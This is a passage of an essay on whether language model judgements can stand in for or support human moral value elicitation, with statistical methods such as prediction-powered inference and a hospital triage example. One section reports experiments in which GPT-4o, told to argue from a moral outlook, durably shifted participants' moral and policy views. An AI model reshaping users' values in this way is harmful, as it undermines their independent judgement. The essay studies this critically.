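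The other issue is that language models are opaque, since nobody can follow in detail the vast number of calculations that produce their answers. Reliabilists say that scientists may trust an opaque model if it has a good record. Their opponents also want to know how the model gets its results, because a flawed procedure can give correct answers for a time.

The two positions in this dispute lead to different research. People with what Flórez Sánchez calls a trustful stance mostly compare a model's answers with human data and look for better prompts and training. People with a distrustful stance look inside the model, for example by comparing its internal activity with recordings from human brains.

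CENTAUR, the version of Llama trained to simulate human behaviour, shows why a good record of predicting people's choices may not be enough. D'Alessandro and Thompson report that when Xie and Zhu removed the descriptions of some tasks from its prompts, it still predicted choices better than traditional psychological models did. It had probably learned general patterns in people's behaviour, such as their tendency to repeat earlier choices. A researcher who used it to test new instructions might wrongly conclude that the instructions made no difference. The hospitals could make the same mistake with a model that had learned only that residents tend to approve of whatever doctors propose, since it would predict their verdicts well until the doctors proposed something the residents hated.

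A model's record of matching human judgements can also look better than it is. D'Alessandro and Thompson examined the data behind the 0.95 correlation that Dillion and colleagues reported, and found that GPT-3.5 had placed about a quarter of the scenarios within 0.25 points of one end of the scale, where no average human rating fell.

But requiring full understanding would be too strict. Nobody fully understands how residents reach their verdicts either, so nobody could confirm that a model reaches them in the same way. Flórez Sánchez thinks the requirement is unrealistic in the short term, and that rejecting every use of models until someone meets it would be too rigid. The paper recommends testing models separately in each area and combining those tests with methods for interpreting what happens inside them. Flórez Sánchez also expects that researchers will still need to collect human data.

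### What people accept and what is right

In *Intuition and Its Critics*, Stich and Tobia distinguish two uses of intuitions that researchers easily confuse. They imagine a woman, Dannisha, who thinks it is permissible to divert a trolley. Researchers in a "mentalist" project use her intuition as evidence about her concept of permissibility, while those in an "extra-mentalist" project use it as evidence that diverting the trolley really is permissible.

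In the extra-mentalist project, only a source's reliability matters. Dannisha's verdicts count because they tend to be correct, if they do, and an equally accurate model's verdicts would count just as much. In the mentalist project, replacing Dannisha with a more accurate judge would change what is being studied.

How researchers should treat disagreement depends on whether they are studying people's concepts or what is right. Stich and Tobia cite research in which American and European internet users distinguished morally between acts and omissions, but rural Tseltal-speaking Maya did not. A researcher studying people's concepts has learned something about two groups, and only needs to say which one she is describing. If she is studying what is right, the disagreement is a problem, because at least one group must be mistaken unless moral truth is relative.

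Another problem for both projects is that people's moral intuitions can depend on the order in which they read the cases, even though reordering the cases changes neither the moral facts nor a person's concepts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers are no less susceptible to this effect than others.

*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends research that in effect treats a model as a better judge than people, rather than treating its responses as predictions of theirs. The paper argues that people misunderstand thought experiments and react to irrelevant details, and that models might soon avoid both faults.

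The paper tests current models on free will and determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens. The models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did. But they were still highly sensitive to framing and question order, and the same sensitivity in people was one reason for looking beyond human participants. The paper concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

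Proving that a model was reliable about right and wrong would also be difficult. Goldman and Pust, whose distinction Stich and Tobia use, were sceptical of relying on intuitions in extra-mentalist projects because nobody has explained how intuitions could track moral truth. Stich and Tobia reply that people were right to trust perception long before anyone could explain how it worked. However, people could check their eyesight by reaching for what they saw, and there is no comparable check on a moral verdict. Researchers would have to compare the model's verdicts with human judgements or with theories partly based on such judgements, so they would still depend on people even in extra-mentalist projects, where the source of a judgement should not matter.

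The source of a judgement matters again when elicitation is meant to give people a say. A model that could predict everyone's judgements would still have no right to answer for them, just as a polling company that could predict every vote in an election would have no right to cast those votes.

### Considered judgements or prompts to reflection

Suppose the hospital board goes beyond recording opinions and tries to reach reflective equilibrium, in which its principles and considered judgements cohere. Could a model's verdict be one of those judgements?

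Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares this method with the way developers train models:

| Reflective equilibrium | Closest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Initial moral judgements | Raw training text |
| Considered judgements | Human ratings and selected examples |
| Moral principles | The patterns of response that the model learns |
| Background theories | Written guidelines, ethical theories and knowledge about the world |

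Brophy does not conclude from the parallel that a trained model has been through a kind of reflection that would give its verdicts some standing. On his view, the designers do the reflecting, because a model's outputs are not beliefs and its principles are not commitments. The designers do not always reflect fully. Brophy says that in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles, the principles may stay fixed whatever the cases show. He proposes that developers should reconsider the principles themselves when a model's outputs are surprising.

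The board could use a model in the same way. Suppose it adopts the principle that the youngest patient always has priority, and a model generates a case in which this would favour a newborn baby over a mother of three. If the board members find that unacceptable, their own reaction is the reason to revise the principle, so the case would be just as useful if the model had produced it by accident.

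A verdict is different. If the model's verdict is that the mother should have the ventilator, a board member may think about it and agree, and the judgement is then her own. If she disagrees, the verdict gives her a reason to reconsider only if she has evidence that the model's verdicts are usually sound. She could then weigh it against her own judgement, as she would advice from an expert on ethics.

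The conditions for considered judgement matter because they remove influences that distort a person's moral sense. Removing them does not help unless there is a moral sense to distort. A coin, for example, is free from fear and self-interest but has no moral sense. So even if a model meets the conditions better than people do, because it is well informed, has no relatives in the hospital and does not get tired, that alone does not give its judgements the authority of a person's.

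Future models might earn a larger role. People reasonably lose some confidence in a judgement when a thoughtful friend disagrees, and a model's disagreement could reasonably have the same effect if the model had proved as thoughtful. Its verdicts would at least have to stay the same when the patients are relabelled, and many tested models changed theirs.

### When a description becomes a verdict

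Talat and colleagues argue that a system that produces moral judgements for any situation creates and reinforces norms, whatever its developers call it, because a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes it as a system that predicts people's ethical judgements. But a user who typed in a situation received an answer such as "It's bad", not a report that most of the people consulted thought it was bad.

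They found signs of this in the paper. The developers had marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct and suggested that Delphi might help to reason about equity and inclusion. A purely descriptive answer would be correct if it matched what the relevant people think, whether or not the developers agreed.

Disagreement also has to be handled differently when a system gives a verdict rather than a description. A description of a city's morality should include residents' conflicting opinions, but a system that gives one verdict has to leave most of them out, and one that endorsed them all would contradict itself. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging does not solve the problem, because ethics develops through debate and dissent from accepted norms. An average of the Canadians' first opinions would not have replaced the discussion that led them to accept a lottery.

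They also object that nobody can hold such a system responsible. If a hospital follows a bad rule, the families can demand an explanation from the board, but they have nobody to argue with if the board replies that it followed the model.

The objection is strong against bare verdicts and weaker against careful forecasts. A forecast such as "About 55% of residents would probably accept this rule, give or take ten points" is not a recommendation in the way that "The younger patient should have the ventilator" is, especially if the hospitals explain how they tested the model. A careful forecast might still influence opinion, as an ordinary poll might.

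Models add a further risk because people in thousands of cities use the same few systems. If residents consult a model before they form an opinion, a later survey may partly measure the model's answers. Their writing may then become training text for the next model. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe a simulation by Peterson (2025) of a related process, in which people rely on a cheap AI source that omits unusual information. After nine generations, public beliefs were 3.2 times further from the truth when the AI source was half price than when it had no discount. The simulation concerned knowledge in general, and nobody has shown that moral opinion behaves the same way. Even so, the hospitals would be wise to survey the residents before publishing a model's forecast.

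## Ways of using model judgements in value elicitation

The hospitals can use a model without letting it answer for the residents. It could help them write the survey, make a small survey more precise, draft statements for residents to approve, or label cases that no resident has judged. Each use relies on the model more than the one before and needs a stricter check.

### Testing the questions

Suppose the hospitals' draft question is "Should doctors stop using scarce ventilators on elderly patients when younger people could benefit?" They ask a model what is ambiguous, leading or missing in the draft. A useful reply would point out that the question leaves out the patients' chances of survival, and that "stop using" suggests doctors are doing something wrong. The hospitals decide which criticisms to accept, and the residents still supply all the answers.

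The hospitals could also have the model play a range of imaginary residents and answer several versions of the question, to see which wordings change the results. Stanford University (2025) describes social scientists using models to run pilot studies and estimate how many people a study needs. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) mention proposals to test attention checks and reverse-worded questions this way.

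But simulated respondents answer surveys differently from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, found that GPT-5.5's simulated respondents agreed with statements more readily than people did, by 0.69 standard deviations, and used the midpoint of the scale more and the ends less. A model that agrees too readily might agree both that younger patients should come first and that age should make no difference. The hospitals might then blame their wording for a contradiction that few residents would express.

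Models also produce many false positives. Hullman and colleagues report that, in the replication of 156 experiments that Wu and Dreher also cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, it would show an effect of wording about as often when the wording made no difference to people as when it did, so its results could not be used to tell which wordings matter.

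Models seem better at ranking effects by size. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, of 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 often predicted correctly which messages would have larger effects, though its estimates were about twice the real size. The hospitals could therefore reasonably use a model to help choose three of twenty wordings to test on people, but not to establish that a wording was neutral.

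To find out what the model missed, the hospitals could ask about twenty residents to read the question and explain it in their own words. They could also survey 1,000 residents, giving half the original wording and half the model's revision. If the ratings run from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 40, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a difference of more than five points would probably not be due to chance. The comparison would not show which wording was fairer, so people on both sides of the dispute should read both.

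### Correcting predictions with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines a small set of human answers with a large set of predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to language models, treating people's answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as extra information that may or may not help.

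Even accurate predictions need this correction. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and others in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but when researchers used them in a regression as if they were human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors are related to a variable the researchers are studying. For example, a model might overestimate approval of the ventilator rule by five points among young residents and underestimate it by five points among old residents. Its overall average could still be right, but its estimate of the gap between the two groups would be off by ten points.

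To use PPI, the hospitals would draw 400 residents at random and ask them to rate the rule from 0 to 100. They would also need the age, sex, education and similar traits of these residents, and anonymous records of the same traits for, say, 200,000 adults in the city. The model predicts a rating for each of the 400 residents and for every record, without having seen any of the real ratings. The estimate of the city's average is then

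estimate = ȳ + λ(F̄ − f̄)

where ȳ is the average rating the 400 residents gave, f̄ is the model's average prediction for those residents, F̄ is its average prediction for the whole city, and λ is the weight the researchers put on the predictions.

Suppose the residents' average is 52, and the model's average prediction is 64 for them and 60 for the city. The higher prediction for the residents suggests that the sample happens to contain too many people of the kinds who approve. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (60 − 64), or 50. The model overestimated the sample's average by 12 points, but a constant overestimate doesn't change the estimate, because it raises F̄ and f̄ equally and cancels out. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains that predictions can be too high or too low on average and still be useful if they are correlated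 with the real answers.

With so many records, F̄ has almost no random error. The variance of the estimate is then about

(σ² − 2λρστ + λ²τ²) / n

where n is the number of residents surveyed, σ is the standard deviation of their ratings, τ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and ρ is the correlation between a resident's rating and the prediction for that resident. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ/τ, which gives

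σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

An ordinary survey has a variance of σ²/n, so the predictions make each human answer worth 1/(1 − ρ²) answers.

| Correlation ρ | Value of each human answer | What 400 residents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 440 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 533 |
| 0.70 | 1.96 | 784 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 4,103 |

GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, but that correlation was across scenarios, so it doesn't show that the last row is achievable. It would be relevant if the hospitals wanted the average approval across 5,000 possible triage rules and surveyed residents about a random 50 of them. Each rule would then count as one observation, so n would be 50.

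For a single rule, each resident is one observation, so the correlation has to be between individual residents' ratings and the model's predictions of them. A model that predicted the same rating for everyone would add no information, however well it ranked different rules. If the hospitals assumed a correlation of 0.95 when the real one was 0.3, they would treat ratings from 100 residents as being as informative as ratings from more than 1,000, when they were only as informative as ratings from about 110.

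### How much the predictions add

Measured gains in precision have been small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have been. Under the formula, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce a gain of that size.

Wei and Zhu tested 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from large American surveys. At best, language models improved estimates of averages as much as adding 2.8% more respondents would for opinions and 2.6% for health. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys did better, at 7.5% and 12.2%. The language models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are not the strongest available. But a stronger model might not do much better, because the predictions relied on traits such as age,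 education and income, which are only weakly related to many opinions.

A language model is most useful when nobody has asked people the question before, because a conventional model then has no answers to train on. Wei and Zhu used GPT-5-mini to predict how people rated their own health, and its predictions correlated at about 0.44 with the actual ratings. A conventional model needed roughly 1,000 human answers to match that. A language model could be similarly useful for a question about a new triage rule.

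The value of the gain depends on how much each answer costs. A 10% gain on 1,000 residents would replace 100 extra answers, which would cost between £78 and £218 at the rates British respondents received for the ventilator survey. The hospitals might prefer to pay for those answers. The gain would matter more if each answer required a long interview at home.

Predictions can also make an estimate worse. If ρ is 0.3, the predictions vary as much as the ratings, and researchers give them full weight (λ = 1), the variance rises to 1.4σ²/n. The estimate from 400 residents would then be only as precise as one from 286 residents without predictions. Researchers therefore usually estimate the best λ from the human answers, but this estimate is poor when the sample is small. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data the predictions help only if ρ is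 greater than 1/√(n − 2). With 400 residents, the threshold is 0.05. If the hospitals analysed only the 12 residents aged over 85, it would be 0.32, so predictions with a correlation of 0.3 would make the estimate worse.

Mani and colleagues also found that using the same answers to choose λ and estimate the average tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by choosing λ on one half of the sample, estimating the average on the other half, then swapping the halves.

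### Why the human sample must be random

The correction works because the 400 residents show how the model errs for the city as a whole. Suppose the hospitals instead recruited volunteers through their own website, and most were health workers who favour the rule. The volunteers' average rating is 70, while the city's is 50. If the model knows only age, sex and education, and the volunteers are typical in these respects, its average prediction will be the same for both groups. F̄ and f̄ then cancel, leaving an estimate of 70. The predictions still narrow the margin of error, so the hospitals would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

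Researchers can give some people a higher chance of selection than others if they know those chances and weight the answers accordingly. But Wei and Zhu warn that PPI does not by itself correct for people who refuse to take part or whom the survey could never reach. No standard number of human answers makes the method safe. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists the response rate, the variability of the answers and the subgroup among the factors that determine how many are needed.

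The hospitals should therefore publish the average and margin of error from the human answers alone beside the combined ones, along with the correlation among the sampled residents. This would show whether the model was useless, but not whether the sample was biased. To check for bias, they could visit a random selection of the residents who did not reply and compare their ratings with those of the residents who did.

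### Drafts that residents approve

Many people find it hard to put their values into words. A model could interview a resident about the ventilator, draft a statement of what matters to her, and let her accept, amend or reject it. If she says she would toss a coin because her mother is 80 and counts as much as anyone, the model might draft "Every patient has an equal claim, whatever their age". She might add "unless one has almost no chance of surviving". Once she approves the words, they can express her values even though a model wrote them, so the argument from expression does not rule them out.

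In Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed in 2024, a model helps each participant describe a value. Other participants then see pairs of values and judge whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. Their judgements form a network in which arrows point towards the values that people consider wiser. Later in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts a joint statement from group members' written opinions and revises it after the members criticise it.

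Approval is good evidence only if residents would reject a draft that misrepresented them. They might accept such a draft because it is well written, because they are tired, or because the conversation has changed their minds. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues reported two experiments on the last possibility. They instructed GPT-4o to reason either from moral rules (deontology) or from consequences (utilitarianism).

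The researchers measured both inclinations with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act does more good than harm, so the two outlooks conflict. In the other ten the act does too little good, and both outlooks reject it. If Rₙ is the proportion of harmful acts a person rejects in the first ten dilemmas and Rₐ the proportion in the other ten, the standard formulas are

U = Rₐ − Rₙ

D = Rₙ / (1 − U)

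where U is the utilitarian inclination and D the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine of the acts that do too little good and five of the beneficial ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83. Someone who rejects every harmful act has a U of 0 and a D of 1.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random, and judged it again. They averaged only about two and a half exchanges per dilemma, but each group moved towards the outlook of its model. Afterwards the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. When they judged the dilemmas alone again two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

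The second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that used no model. All participants also gave their views on 11 imaginary local policies, including compulsory vaccination and enforced quarantine. The deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian model also shifted people's inclinations, but had no consistent effect on their views of the policies.

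Lyu and colleagues think people internalised the models' arguments. The first experiment cannot fully show this, because participants saw the same dilemmas each time and may have remembered what the model had said. The policy results suggest a broader change, but they rely on a statistical analysis linking policy views to moral inclinations, which is weaker evidence than directly comparing the groups' support for each policy.

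Both models also had instructions to reason from one outlook, which an interviewer that drafts residents' own values would not have. The experiments therefore show how much a slanted interviewer could influence people, and probably exaggerate the influence of an ordinary one. But ordinary models also tend to favour fairness over loyalty, so their drafts might make appeals to fairness more persuasive than appeals to duty towards one's own community.

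Influencing people's views during elicitation can be acceptable, as it was for the Canadians who came to accept a lottery after hearing several sides. It is harder to justify when a resident has talked only to one model.

The hospitals could test for unwanted influence by recording each resident's verdict and reasons before the conversation, then randomly assigning residents to interviewers with different outlooks. If the statements residents approve depend on the interviewer, they partly reflect the interviewer's values. The hospitals could also ask residents two weeks later, without the model, whether they still endorse their statements.

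Another check is to include some drafts deliberately altered to give the wrong reason, and to tell residents about this afterwards. Suppose residents accept 90% of the faithful drafts and 60% of the altered ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a draft is faithful by only 1.5. If residents accept 5% of the altered drafts instead, it multiplies those odds by 18.

### Labels without human judgements

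Some researchers want to label moral cases without human judgements. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that other researchers had developed for tasks such as checking answers to maths problems. ICM takes a base model and a list of unlabelled claims, and labels each claim true or false.

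ICM looks for the set of labels that fits together best according to the model. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − C

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its current label, P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other labelled claims, C is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two parts. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" contradict each other if both are labelled true.

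Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives a few claims random labels.
2. It proposes a label for a new claim or a change to an old one.
3. It repairs any contradictions.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which stops the search from settling too early on a poor set of labels.

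Suppose the algorithm changes the label on "Hospitals may sell the last ventilator to the highest bidder" from true to false. Given the other labels, the model's probability for this claim's label rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and its probability for the label on each of two related claims rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The sum of the log probabilities increases by about 1.35, so the algorithm keeps the change if it creates no contradiction.

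Alizadeh and colleagues used four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B) and three datasets. The first was a sample of 2,024 items from the Norm Bank, the collection of human judgements behind Delphi. ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time with every model. Asking the models directly, including versions post-trained as chatbots, produced fewer matches.

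The second was ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios. The researchers used 1,024 items from each of four areas, and the results varied considerably between areas:

| Area | Model | Accuracy when asked directly | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Comparing outcomes | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Comparing outcomes | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
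| Comparing outcomes | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

The third dataset combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, to test whether the models' judgements upheld the same rights for everyone. The average error rate across the four models was 12.0% for the base models, 9.9% for the chatbots and 4.1% for ICM.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models already have considerable capacity for moral reasoning, which ICM can bring out. The results are impressive for a method that sees no human labels, but human judgements still define success in all three tests. Accuracy on the Norm Bank and ETHICS means agreement with people's labels, and the rights in the third test come from a declaration that people wrote. Both datasets were public before developers trained these models, so ICM may have recovered some labels the models had seen.

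Labels can be coherent without tracking what is right, since the claims might fit together equally well if "true" meant "legal", "polite" or "what most Americans would say". Alizadeh and colleagues report that ICM seems to work only when the concept researchers want is already prominent in the model. Researchers cannot tell which concept the labels track without comparing them with human judgements.

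The ventilator question is harder than these tests suggest. ETHICS kept a short scenario only if enough of its English-speaking annotators agreed on it, for example four out of five. A rule that divides a city in half would probably not have met this requirement. ICM would still give such a rule a single label, with no indication that residents disagree.

If the hospitals had ICM label 5,000 triage cases, they would need to survey residents about a random sample of those cases. They could then compare the two sets of judgements to detect a mismatch and use the human judgements to correct the total, as in PPI.

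### Training on AI feedback

Developers also use model judgements to train other models. In training on AI feedback, a model compares two answers to a prompt and chooses the better one, usually by applying written principles. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers during post-training. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI. In January 2026 it said that its Claude models use the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People write the principles, and a model judges how they apply to each case.

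Alizadeh and colleagues went further by also doing without human labels. They used ICM to label 4,000 items from the Norm Bank and trained a reward model on them. This model labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000 items, and they trained a final reward model on the whole set. About 98% of the labels therefore came from a model trained on another model's labels. The final reward model agreed with human judgements on 71% to 75% of the test items, close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels.

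The researchers could measure this only because they had kept human labels for the test. If the test labels had also come from ICM, a high score would have shown only that the reward model had learned to imitate ICM, including its mistakes.

### When model judgements pass as human data

This circularity can arise unintentionally. Paid respondents may copy answers from a chatbot, or someone may publish a dataset without recording which labels came from a model. Later researchers may then treat the model's judgements as human ones. Wei and Zhu cite several warnings that AI-generated answers threaten the integrity of surveys.

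A benchmark can rank models in the wrong order if some of its supposedly human labels come from a model. Suppose each item is a yes-or-no question, and 30% of the labels come from model A, which agrees with people 80% of the time. Model B is a copy of A. Model C agrees with people 84% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. B would score about 86% on this benchmark and C about 80%, even though C agrees with people more often.

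| | Agreement with people | Agreement with A | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 80% | 100% | 86% |
| Model C | 84% | 70% | 80% |

Model B scores six points higher although it is further from human opinion. If developers then choose B to label the next dataset, A's mistakes will spread further.

Contamination also weakens PPI. Suppose residents' average rating of the ventilator rule is 40, the model predicts 60 for everyone, and a quarter of respondents paste in the model's answer. The survey average is then 45, and so is the PPI estimate, because PPI treats the pasted answers as human ones. In other cases, pasted answers could raise the correlation between the predictions and the sample, making the model look more useful than it is.

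To guard against this, researchers can record who or what produced each judgement, the date and, for a model's judgement, the exact version. The version matters because, as Bickley notes, companies can change or retire a model without notice. The hospitals could also question a random subset of residents in person. If the online answers were noticeably closer than the in-person answers to a popular chatbot's, some online respondents might have been consulting it.
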